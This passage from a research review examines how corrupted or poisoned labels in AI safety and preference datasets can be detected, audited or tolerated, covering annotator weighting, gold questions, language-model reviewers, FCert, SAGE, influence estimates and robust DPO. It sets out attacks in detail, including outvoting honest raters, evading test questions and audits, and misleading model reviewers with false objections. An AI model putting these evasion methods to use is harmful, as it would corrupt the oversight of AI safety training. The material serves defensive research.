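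Honest mistakes may not be independent either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions change many annotators' judgments at the same time. Three people who label under the same conditions could then make the same mistake.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene method, named after two statisticians, tries to correct this without knowing any true answers. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each annotator gets safe and unsafe examples right. It then recomputes the labels, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For an annotator who is right with probability $r$ on both kinds of example, the weight is

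$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Someone who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and someone who guesses has a weight of 0. Someone who usually lies has a negative weight, so the method learns to treat their reports as evidence for the opposite.

An attacker can get around accuracy-weighted voting by labeling most examples correctly. Suppose each vote is weighted by the log-odds of the annotator's past accuracy. Two honest annotators, each right 80% of the time, mark a request "unsafe", and an attacker who has labeled 95% of examples correctly falsely marks it "safe". The honest votes add up to 2.77 and the attacker's vote counts for 2.94, so the request is labeled "safe", although a simple majority would have labeled it correctly.

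In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared eight ways of combining workers' answers. They added simulated malicious workers to two real datasets whose ordinary workers were right about 80% of the time. Dawid–Skene was among the most robust methods when the malicious workers lied about every task, but among the least robust when they lied only about a chosen 10% or 20% of tasks. In the second case, its overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, because they answered all the other tasks truthfully.

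Dawid–Skene became better at detecting attackers as they gave false answers on more tasks. This is a weakness for safety labels, because an attacker may want to corrupt the labels on only one subject. More answers per task helped, and the dataset with 20 per task withstood attacks better than the one with three. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes a more elaborate attack that disguises malicious workers as normal ones and works even when the attacker has only partial knowledge. It also proposes two defences that reduced the damage.

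### Hidden test questions

Companies also check annotators with hidden test questions, often called gold questions, to which the company already knows the answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 400 examples would see 20 test questions.

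Good test questions are expensive, so companies reuse them, and workers can spot the repeats by comparing notes. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes a simulation of this based on records of a real job with 336 workers and 2,700 questions. In the simulation, all the workers shared what they had seen and answered carefully only when a question looked like a test. When 4.4% of the questions were tests, workers could finish in about a fifth of the usual time and still keep their average test score above the 70% pass mark. When only a tenth of the workers took part, they saved almost no time.

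These workers wanted to save effort, but an attacker could use the same knowledge to lie on every question that was not a test. Test questions are harder to recognise when they make up a larger share of the job. In a simplified model where each worker answered 30 questions and more than 16% of the questions were tests, the colluders had less than a 20% chance of recognising a test question a quarter of the way through the job.

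An attacker who wants to falsify only a few labels may not need to recognise the tests. If 5% of questions are tests and the attacker lies on ten questions at random, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a test. If the tests are all easy, an attacker who lies only on hard cases will pass every test.

Test questions for annotators have to be fairly easy. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a test question for preference annotators needs a nearly certain answer and must look like an ordinary question. They use a reward model to find the pairs with the clearest winner, and suggest using between a few tens and a hundred of them. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than questions that told people which option to pick. They measure attention well,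 but they are weak evidence of whether someone labels boundary-defining examples honestly.

### Checking and paying preference annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why close cases make poor tests. In their model, an annotator considers a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If $p$ is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response, and $p_e$ is the probability that an expert does, the two agree with probability

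$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$$

When both probabilities are 95%, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90% of the time. When both are 60%, they agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. An expert would have to inspect many close cases to tell a careful annotator from one who flips coins. On three of four preference datasets, the paper estimates that a company would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. The researchers consider this infeasible for an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week and is reviewed weekly.

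One proposal is to ask the same annotator the same question twice. A careful annotator will usually repeat their answer even if other people disagree with it, whereas one who answers by coin flip will repeat it only half the time. This method needs no expert and works on ambiguous pairs. But it would not catch an attacker who marks every question about chemicals "unsafe", because their answers would be consistent.

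The same paper compares two ways of paying annotators based on $n$ checks. One pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes, and the other raises pay steadily with the score. The paper measures how much worse off the company is than if it could observe quality perfectly. This loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with the bonus and $1/n$ with rising pay. Four times as many checks would therefore cut the loss by somewhat more than half with the bonus and by three quarters with rising pay. The bonus does worse partly because annotators can reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass.

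Both schemes are designed for people who would rather work less. Neither would deter someone whom an attacker pays more than the bonus.

### Where honest experts disagree

Extra labels also help least near the boundary, because honest experts disagree most there. Suppose they give the intended label 98% of the time on clear cases and 70% of the time on close ones. The majority is then wrong this often:

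| | Three honest annotators | Two honest, one corrupt | Five honest annotators | Four honest, one corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 0.1% | 4% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Close case | 22% | 51% | 16% | 35% |

A corrupt annotator in a group of three would get the label they want on about half of the close cases they label. A company reviewing the votes would see nothing unusual, since honest annotators often split two to one on such cases.

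There may not be a single intended label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to research showing that disagreement can reflect ambiguous wording or different values as well as mistakes, and that majority voting can under-represent some groups. Removing annotators who seem unreliable also has a drawback. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

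Such a filter can therefore move a safety boundary even without an attacker. A disciplined liar would also pass it more easily than an honest person who finds the questions hard. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers make very different choices about how many annotators to use and how to combine their answers, often without fully explaining why. Outsiders may struggle to judge how much protection a particular dataset has.

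Developers can at least keep the individual votes, not just the majority label. They could then send split decisions to another group of experts, which is affordable when there are only a few hundred examples.

### A language model as the second reviewer

A language model costs less than a second expert, but a dishonest annotator may be able to talk it out of a correct judgment. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, asked models to classify social-media posts as hateful or normal. They then showed each model an invented annotator's objection, which always argued for the wrong label, and asked it to judge again. Some objections only contradicted the model. Others gave a false explanation of the post, proposed a different standard for what counts as hateful, or did both. On one of the two datasets, accuracy changed as follows:

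| Model | Before the objection | After simple contradiction | After the most damaging objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so three of the four models ended up worse than chance. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were almost equally accurate at first, but Gemini's accuracy fell twice as much, so ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how easily an annotator could mislead a model. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

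Most of the models were more easily misled into labeling a harmless post hateful than the reverse. Gemma's accuracy fell from 91% to 30% on harmless posts but only from 65% to 60% on hateful ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite weakness, so a developer cannot assume that a misled reviewer will flag harmless posts rather than miss hateful ones.

Lu and colleagues added a truthful annotator's note before the false one. This raised Qwen's accuracy from 22% to 54%, but mainly because the model called nearly everything hateful. It correctly labeled 99.8% of hateful posts and 7.6% of harmless ones. Asking Qwen afterwards to judge without relying on the annotator brought its accuracy to only 44%. The same request improved Gemma's accuracy by about two percentage points.

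In all these tests of defences, the model's first judgment was more accurate than its judgment after the defence. A developer who uses a model as a second reviewer should therefore show it the example and the policy without the annotator's label or reasons, and save its first judgment. If the model and the annotator disagree, another person can read both arguments. Several copies of one model add little protection, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

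### Many models, each with part of the data

Some false labels will get past any review, but partition voting limits their effect. Deep partition aggregation, a version described in *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024), divides the training examples into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so a false label can change only one vote.

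Suppose 50 classifiers vote 40 to 10 that a request is unsafe. If an attacker changes 14 votes, the result is still 26 to 24, and a fifteenth change makes it a tie. The decision can therefore withstand 14 label flips, or 15 if ties go to the original answer. This holds wherever the attacker places the flips, as long as the developer assigns examples to parts by their text alone. If the assignment also depended on the label, a flip could move an example from one part to another and change two votes.

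A developer with 500 labels would have only ten for each of the 50 classifiers. Wu and Wei's formula for the task of spotting false statements gives a sense of what this costs. On a 72-billion-parameter model, it puts a probe's error at about 0.26 with 500 labels and 0.49 with ten, barely better than guessing. (Ten labels is below the range they tested, so the second figure is an extrapolation.)

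Weak classifiers also produce close votes, which are easier to overturn. If 50 classifiers trained on ten labels each were right 60% of the time, a typical vote would be 30 to 20, and five flips would tie it. Dividing the same 500 labels into ten parts of 50 might produce classifiers that are right 80% of the time, but three flips would tie a typical vote of eight to two. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is correct, switching to another defence would improve robustness by at most a constant factor, so larger gains would require more labels or an easier task.

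Developers also need to decide which examples to keep in the same part. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, 18 poisoned submissions became about 60 training examples. If those examples were scattered at random over 50 parts, they would reach about 35 classifiers, enough to overturn even a 40–10 vote. If all the examples from one submission stayed in the same part, the attacker could reach at most 18 classifiers. Keeping together everything from one account, or all of one annotator's labels, would limit the attacker further. The developer would need reliable records of where each example came from, and each part would still have to cover every subject.

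Training 50 large classifiers would be expensive. Safety probes suit the method better, because all 50 can read the same activations from one model.

### A guarantee from three examples

FCert is designed for classifiers with only a few examples per class. It uses an existing model, which the developer must trust, to turn each text or image into a list of numbers. Similar items should get similar lists. To classify a new item, FCert measures the distance between its list and that of every labelled example, discards the largest and smallest distances within each class, and averages the rest. It then picks the class with the smallest average.

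With three examples per class, FCert discards the smallest and largest distances in each class and keeps the middle one. Suppose a new request lies at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the safe examples and 6, 7 and 9 from the unsafe ones. The middle distances are 2 and 7, so FCert marks the request "safe".

Now suppose an attacker can replace one example in each class with anything. To make the safe class look as distant as possible, the attacker replaces its nearest example with one very far away. The distances become 2, 3 and something huge, so the middle distance is 3. To make the unsafe class look as close as possible, the attacker replaces its farthest example with one almost identical to the request, and the middle distance becomes 6. Since 3 is less than 6, no attack of this size can change the decision. If FCert had averaged all three distances, the one distant example could have made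 the safe class look farther away than the unsafe one.

The guarantee disappears if the attacker controls two of the three examples in a class, because the middle distance can then be almost anything. In general, the guarantee can cover only attacks that corrupt fewer than half of the examples in each class, so the limit is seven when each class has 16. Wang, Zou and Jia also proved that their calculation cannot be improved without further assumptions. If FCert certifies a decision against a given number of corrupted examples, some attack that corrupts one more can change the decision or produce a tie.

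Many decisions get a weaker guarantee or none, especially near the boundary. If the distances were 4, 5 and 6 to the safe examples and 5.5, 6 and 7 to the unsafe ones, FCert would again mark the request "safe". But one corrupted example in each class could raise the middle distance to the safe examples from 5 to 6 and lower the middle distance to the unsafe ones from 6 to 5.5, which would reverse the decision.

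The researchers tested FCert on images and newsgroup posts, with 5 to 15 examples per class in the image tests. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as standard methods. Under attack, it guaranteed more correct decisions than partition voting did. They did not test it on safety labels, where it may work less well. FCert relies on members of a class resembling one another, but a request about counterfeiting has more in common with a harmless question about stage money than with a request about malware. It would probably work better with a separate classifier for each policy.

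FCert also assumes that the developer fixes the number of examples in each class. If an attacker swaps the labels of one safe and one unsafe example, each class contains one corrupted example and the guarantee applies as described. Flipping only one label would leave four examples in one class and two in the other, which the developer would notice. The guarantee does not cover backdoors, because it holds only if the attacker cannot alter the new request.

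## Can corrupted labels be found before training?

Developers can find many corrupted labels before training by comparing each label with features that a model learned without seeing those labels. These tests work less well where classes overlap, as safe and unsafe requests often do. An attacker who knows which test a developer uses can also choose label flips that the test will miss.

Checking the finished model instead is unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped preference labels at random and measured the average gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Halving that gap required corrupting about 16% of the labels for one reward model and 33% for another. Accuracy did not fall in step with the gap, so a developer who watched only accuracy could underestimate the damage.

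### How the tests work

The simplest test compares an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours. As in FCert, these are the examples to which a model gives the most similar lists of numbers, or features. The suspicion score is the share of the $k$ nearest neighbours that carry a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours whose label differs from } y_i}{k}$$

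Suppose an attacker takes a request for a home printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes and relabels it "safe". Four of its five nearest neighbours are counterfeiting requests marked "unsafe", and the fifth is a question about stage money marked "safe". Because four of the five labels differ from the request's own, its score is 0.8. A developer who deletes every example scoring above 0.5 therefore removes it.

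The question about stage money, which is correctly marked "safe", may have the same four counterfeiting requests among its five neighbours. It then scores 0.8 too, and the developer deletes an example that helps define the boundary and is hard to replace. If an attacker flipped its label to "unsafe", its score would drop to 0.2 and the false label would pass. The central difficulty in auditing labels is that a correct label near the boundary can look more suspicious than a false one. Shi and colleagues suspected this problem when removing more than 4% of their preference pairs stopped helping.

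Another test measures how well each example fits its class as a whole. If $f_i$ is the example's feature list, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, scaled the same way, the score is

$$p(i) = \max_c\,(f_i\cdot\mu_c) - f_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}$$

The products measure similarity, so the score is zero when the example is most similar to its own class and positive when it is more similar to another. False labels distort the class averages, so a trimmed version computes the averages, drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average, and recomputes them.

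Spectral methods instead take all the examples with one label, find the direction in which their features vary most, and flag the examples that lie farthest along it. SPECTRE, a refined version, first estimates the class's average and spread in a way that a few outliers can't distort much. A related method, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one.

Confident learning uses a classifier's predictions to find suspect labels. The developer trains the classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this with different splits until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. A label is suspect if the classifier predicts a different class with at least as much confidence as it usually has in that class for examples labelled with it.

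Influence estimates need a trusted set. They approximate how the model's loss on the trusted examples would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply the idea to preference pairs. For pair $d_i$, the influence is

$$I(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

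Here $\nabla \ell(d_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on that pair, $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. In a model with a single weight and $H = 1$, suppose the trusted gradient is −2 and the pair's gradient is 0.5. Training on the pair lowers the weight, but raising the weight would reduce the loss on the trusted set. The influence is −(−2 × 0.5) = 1, and a positive value means the pair makes the model worse on trusted examples.

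### Why the features matter more than the test

Dey and Islam tested several of these methods against FLIP, the backdoor that changes 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images and leaves the images unchanged. Their defender has no trusted labels and does not know which classes are under attack. The detection score below is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

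They ran the same neighbour test on three sets of features, with an attack that makes a model take dogs for cats:

| Where the features came from | Detection score |
|---|---|
| A network trained on the corrupted labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since a defender with correct labels would have no false ones to find. It rules out the possibility that this kind of network produces poor features. A network trained on the corrupted labels has learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so their neighbours are cats and the false labels look normal.

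Untouched features don't help every method. Activation clustering did worse on them, falling from 0.903 to 0.122 within the "cat" class. It looks for the separate group of examples that forms when a network learns the trigger, regardless of how well each example fits its label. DINOv2 never learned the trigger, so no such group formed.

Computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as training the network once. SPECTRE requires a network already trained on the suspect labels, so a developer who uses it and then retrains has to train the network fully twice.

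However, DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of object in this collection very well. Dey and Islam did not test images unlike its training data, such as medical scans, where its features might separate the classes badly. They also used only one dataset, one type of network and one trigger that worked.

### How much clean data each audit deletes

Any audit can catch most false labels if it deletes enough. Dey and Islam therefore counted how many correctly labelled images each method would delete in order to catch 90% of the 1,500 false labels:

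| Method | Features | Trucks taken for deer | Dogs taken for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, trimmed | DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | corrupted network | 8,555 | not reached |
| Activation clustering | corrupted network | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | corrupted network | 11,145 | not reached |
| Each image's training loss | corrupted network | 14,382 | 29,393 |

Two methods failed to catch 90% of the false labels for dogs and cats even after deleting half of every class. The comparison makes all the methods look better than they would be in practice, because finding the exact cut-off that catches 90% requires knowing which labels are false. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which a real defender could use, the neighbour test caught 91% of the false labels for trucks and deer but 68% for dogs and cats. Using 1,000 trusted images to set the cut-off raised the figure for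 dogs and cats to 82%.

Dey and Islam then retrained the network on the images each audit left. For trucks and deer, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.0%. The class-average test deleted 2,981, cut the rate to 0.2%, and produced a network 1.3 points more accurate on ordinary images. For dogs and cats, the attack still succeeded 51% of the time after SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, and 24% of the time after the class-average test deleted 2,728. A clean network mistakes only 6% of the trigger-bearing dogs for cats, so the backdoor still works at 24%.

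Dogs and cats overlap more than trucks and deer. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs whose label an attacker could change to "cat" and still match at least half of their neighbours' labels, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer in this way. Those 265 dogs already lie among cats, so the neighbour test would accept their false labels and delete most of their correct ones.

About a quarter of the attack also remained for two other overlapping pairs, which had 72 and 82 such images. Twenty-nine of the 90 possible pairs had no such images, but the researchers trained networks for only one of them, so whether the audit would work as well on the other 28 is uncertain. Safe and unsafe requests about the same subject probably overlap more like images of dogs and cats than like images of trucks and deer.

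### A better detection score, a less safe model

When every method deleted the same 2,728 images from the dog and cat data, the detection scores were almost useless for predicting which retrained network would be safest:

| Method, on DINOv2 features | Detection score | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 23.0% |
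| Class averages, trimmed | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The detection score covers the whole ranking of 50,000 labels, but a defender deletes only the top of it. Suppose a test ranked 2,000 correct labels first, then all 1,500 false ones, then the remaining correct labels. Its detection score would be 0.959, the same as confident learning's, but deleting the top 2,728 labels would remove the 2,000 correct ones and only 728 of the 1,500 false ones.

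A measure that concentrates on the top of the ranking separates good methods from bad ones much better, but it is still imperfect. It ranked the trimmed averages above the untrimmed ones, even though the untrimmed ones left a slightly lower attack success rate. That difference may be noise, since it is about as large as the variation between training runs. A developer can avoid the problem by planting known false labels in a copy of the data, running the audit and retraining, as Dey and Islam did.

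### When the attacker knows the audit

Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the defender's features and scoring code. This attacker considered the same candidate flips but used only those with low suspicion scores. In the dog and cat data, the class-average test found 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips, although it had protected the network far less well against an attacker unaware of the defence.

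The neighbour test is harder to evade partly because, with 20 neighbours, its score can take only 21 values, which leaves the attacker little room for fine adjustments. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could flip 579 labels and still pass the class-average test, but only five and still pass the neighbour test.

Switching to a test the attacker had not prepared for did not make the network clearly safer. In one experiment, the defender deleted 5% of the data, and the attacker had prepared to evade the class-average test. That test caught 28% of the false labels, while the neighbour test caught 45%. After retraining, the attack succeeded 24% of the time with the class-average test and 22% with the neighbour test, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Dey and Islam conclude that beyond some point, catching more false labels stops reducing the attack's success.

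They do not say where that point lies. It cannot be the same everywhere, because deletion completely removed the attack on trucks and deer. The result means that a defender should not assume that catching 50% more false labels will halve the danger a model poses.

Having to evade the audit also made the attack much less successful. The unrestricted attack succeeded 95% of the time. Deleting data lowered the attack's success rate by only four or five percentage points in these experiments, which implies that the stealthy flips succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no deletion. An attacker who could also choose the new labels might do better, since this one could choose only which labels to flip.

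### Starting from verified examples

A trusted set gives the defender a reference that the attacker has not tampered with. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this set can be very small if it includes known poison as well as clean examples. The default set for the ten-class image collection has 22 images, with two clean images from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned.

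SAGE compares every other training image with those 22. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, the estimated chance that image $i$ is poisoned is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The number $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images dominate the average. SAGE deletes an image if this average is at least one half. SAGE fits nothing to the 22 images, so it cannot overfit them. The features come from a network trained on a separate collection.

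Against three attacks that each used 500 poisoned images and no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average while deleting fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE did less well against four backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of images with the trigger. On a dataset with 200 classes, it found only half the poisoned images, but this still cut one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

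All seven attacks altered images and kept their labels, so the study is only indirect evidence about label flips. Its finding that balanced clean examples work better probably applies to label flips too. When the clean examples covered every class equally, two confirmed poisons were enough to find most of the rest, and SAGE wrongly deleted about 200 clean images. When the clean examples were drawn at random, it took about five confirmed poisons, and SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. For a safety dataset, this suggests verifying a few examples on every subject and on both sides of the boundary before adding more on any one subject.

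Han and colleagues did not test what happens if the trusted set is itself corrupted, but we can estimate the effect from the formula. A poisoned image that closely resembles both verified poisons and none of the clean images scores close to 1. If someone has recorded one of those two poisons as clean, the score falls to just under one half, and SAGE keeps the image. One false entry out of 22 could therefore let through every poisoned image of that kind.

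Other defences have failed this way in experiments. Han and colleagues cite earlier work on five methods that rely on examples presumed clean, all of which broke down when less than 1% of those examples were poisoned. One method did worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was poisoned. For the trusted set, a developer should therefore choose people who had no part in labelling the main dataset, and have more than one of them check each example.

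### Audits of preference labels

Min and colleagues tested influence estimates on biased annotators. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second dataset of the same size, they flipped 4.2% to favour more sycophantic responses. Their trusted sets contained pairs whose preferred response was short, or was helpful without being sycophantic.

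Influence estimates had a detection score of 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy. Four simpler tests, including distance from the trusted examples and the reward model's own confidence, scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Those tests used a reward model trained on the biased labels, which may have made them less effective, as it did in Dey and Islam's experiment.

A detection score of 0.80 still means many false alarms. To catch 80% of the labels flipped towards length (about 790), a developer would also have to flag about 4,700 correct ones. For sycophancy, catching 500 false labels would mean flagging about 7,300 correct ones.

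The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels in the original data to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The trusted set could be as small as 50 pairs, but it had to resemble the training data. When it came from another dataset, the detection score fell to 0.62. The trusted set also had to target the bias in question, which is harder when a defender does not know what an attacker wants.

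*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a real safety failure in OLMo 2, an open language model with published training data, to its preference labels. During DPO, the model learned to comply with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in internal activations between complying with and refusing such requests, then searched the 378,000 preference pairs for those that pushed the model in the same direction. They used activations from the model before DPO, when the preference labels had not yet influenced them.

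Many of the highest-ranked pairs looked mislabelled, with compliance marked as better than refusal. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than a language-model judge or a gradient-based method did. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the responses, and dropping the data from the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%. The researchers could do this only because the developers had recorded which model wrote each response. The search cost about $30 in computing time, but the researchers could begin it only after a first training run had revealed the problem.

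*Concept Influence* (2026) helps explain why a method that uses so little compute can work. Simple probes approximate a form of influence estimate and run more than ten times faster.

But filtering often fails when a behaviour doesn't come from a small group of examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied Goodfire's method to sycophancy and removed 60,000 pairs without reducing sycophancy. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried several filtering methods on seven behaviours that a newer OLMo model showed after supervised fine-tuning. For most of them, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible did no better than removing 10% at random. Refusal was the exception, which is encouraging for anyone auditing safety labels. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already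 acquired most of the other behaviours before fine-tuning.

They also ran a test with known bad data, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The mixture made a model give broadly misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
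| Influence estimates | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Influence estimates found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation-based method, but the model retrained after filtering with them gave twice as many misaligned answers. Here too, the share of bad data found was a poor predictor of the retrained model's behaviour. The judge may be less successful at finding subtly flipped labels, because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it.

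Poisoned labels are harder to find when they are disguised. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on the preference data for an image generator. Detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 5% of clean pairs.

Deleting suspicious pairs is usually safer than reversing their labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The most consistent method deleted pairs when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with the label. On a safety dataset, this raised the average score of the trained chatbot's answers from 6.3 to 8.5, whereas flipping the same labels lowered it to 3.2. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and many other pairs had vague prompts or two bad responses, which flipping cannot fix. Swapping probably worked better for Goodfire because its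 search was narrower and found mostly reversed labels.

### With only a few hundred labels

Deleting suspicious examples makes less sense in a small dataset. A developer who removes the most suspicious 6% of 500 expert labels loses 30 labels, many of them for close cases that experts were paid to decide. Having a second expert review those 30 costs little and lets the developer keep the correct ones.

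The scores may not save much reading. If ten of the 500 labels are false and a test performs as well as influence estimates did on the bias towards length, someone would have to review about 170 examples to find eight of the ten. A company might as well have experts check all 500 and use the scores to decide which labels need a third opinion.

Features are less of a problem, because a team training a safety probe already has a language model's activations for every example. Those activations are suitable as long as the language model did not train on the labels under test. Finding enough close neighbours is harder. Five hundred labels spread over ten subjects leave 50 per subject, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a request about counterfeiting would include many that have little to do with counterfeiting.

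The neighbour test can also miss a small group of similar examples that share a false label. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of each harmless question about ChatGPT would mostly be the other 59 or so with the same false label, so the test would find almost no disagreement. Comparing the questions with class averages might work better, because a harmless question about ChatGPT probably has more in common with ordinary user queries than with jailbreaks.

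## Can training tolerate corrupted labels that are never found?

Training can tolerate many false labels if they are random, but deliberately chosen ones are much harder to withstand. The first DPO defence designed for label flips chosen by an attacker helped when 20% or 30% of the labels had been flipped, but made little difference or did harm at 5%.

Partition voting also limits the effect of unseen false labels, but it requires many models. The methods below train only one.

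### Methods built for random errors

Ordinary training tolerates some random label errors. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that swapping 10% of preference labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Higher error rates do more damage, and several variants of DPO try to correct for such errors.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$. If $L$ is the ordinary loss on a pair and $L'$ is the loss with the label reversed, their corrected loss is

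$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The earlier pair had a loss of 0.41 under the correct label and 1.10 under the false one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, the corrected losses are −0.11 and 1.62. If 30% of labels really are false, the average is 0.7 × (−0.11) + 0.3 × 1.62, or about 0.41, which matches the loss under the correct label. When the researchers flipped 40% of labels at random, a model trained to write favourable film reviews scored 0.99 for positive sentiment with the correction and 0.88 without it.

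*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which needs no estimate of the share of flipped labels. It gives less weight to pairs whose recorded label the model assigns a low probability. At the default setting, the weight is proportional to that probability. With 40% of labels flipped at random, GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers 62% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary DPO.

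Both methods can backfire when an attacker concentrates the flips. Consider a group of nearly identical pairs on one subject, and suppose the model can learn that subject separately from the rest. With enough training, the two loss formulas lead to these probabilities for the correct preference:

| Correct labels in the group | Ordinary DPO | Noise-corrected DPO, assuming 30% flips | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
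| 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 0% |

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, about 70% remain correct in every large group, so both methods recover the right preference. If an attacker reduces the share of correct labels in one group to 40%, both methods strengthen the attack. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their correction makes each false label push harder in the wrong direction. The correction relies on correct labels outnumbering false ones, which an attacker can prevent on a single subject.

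Dr. DPO is one of several distributionally robust methods, which are designed to work on data somewhat different from the data collected. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses different prompts, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses uncertainty about what people prefer. Neither method is designed for an attacker who picks individual labels to flip.

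Another approach limits the influence of any one label. When a model gives the correct label 99% probability, a false label produces a loss of 4.6 under the usual loss function, and that loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which can never exceed 1. Its guarantee covers neural networks as well as linear models, and according to *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), the method can be used without knowing the corruption rate. However, it assumes that labels are corrupted at random.

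Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, go further with Hölder-DPO, which multiplies each pair's push on the model by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label and $\gamma$ is a positive setting. If $\gamma$ is 2 and $p$ is 1%, the push falls from 0.99 to about 0.0001. They also prove that ordinary DPO and four earlier variants, including the two above, never fully ignore an implausible label.

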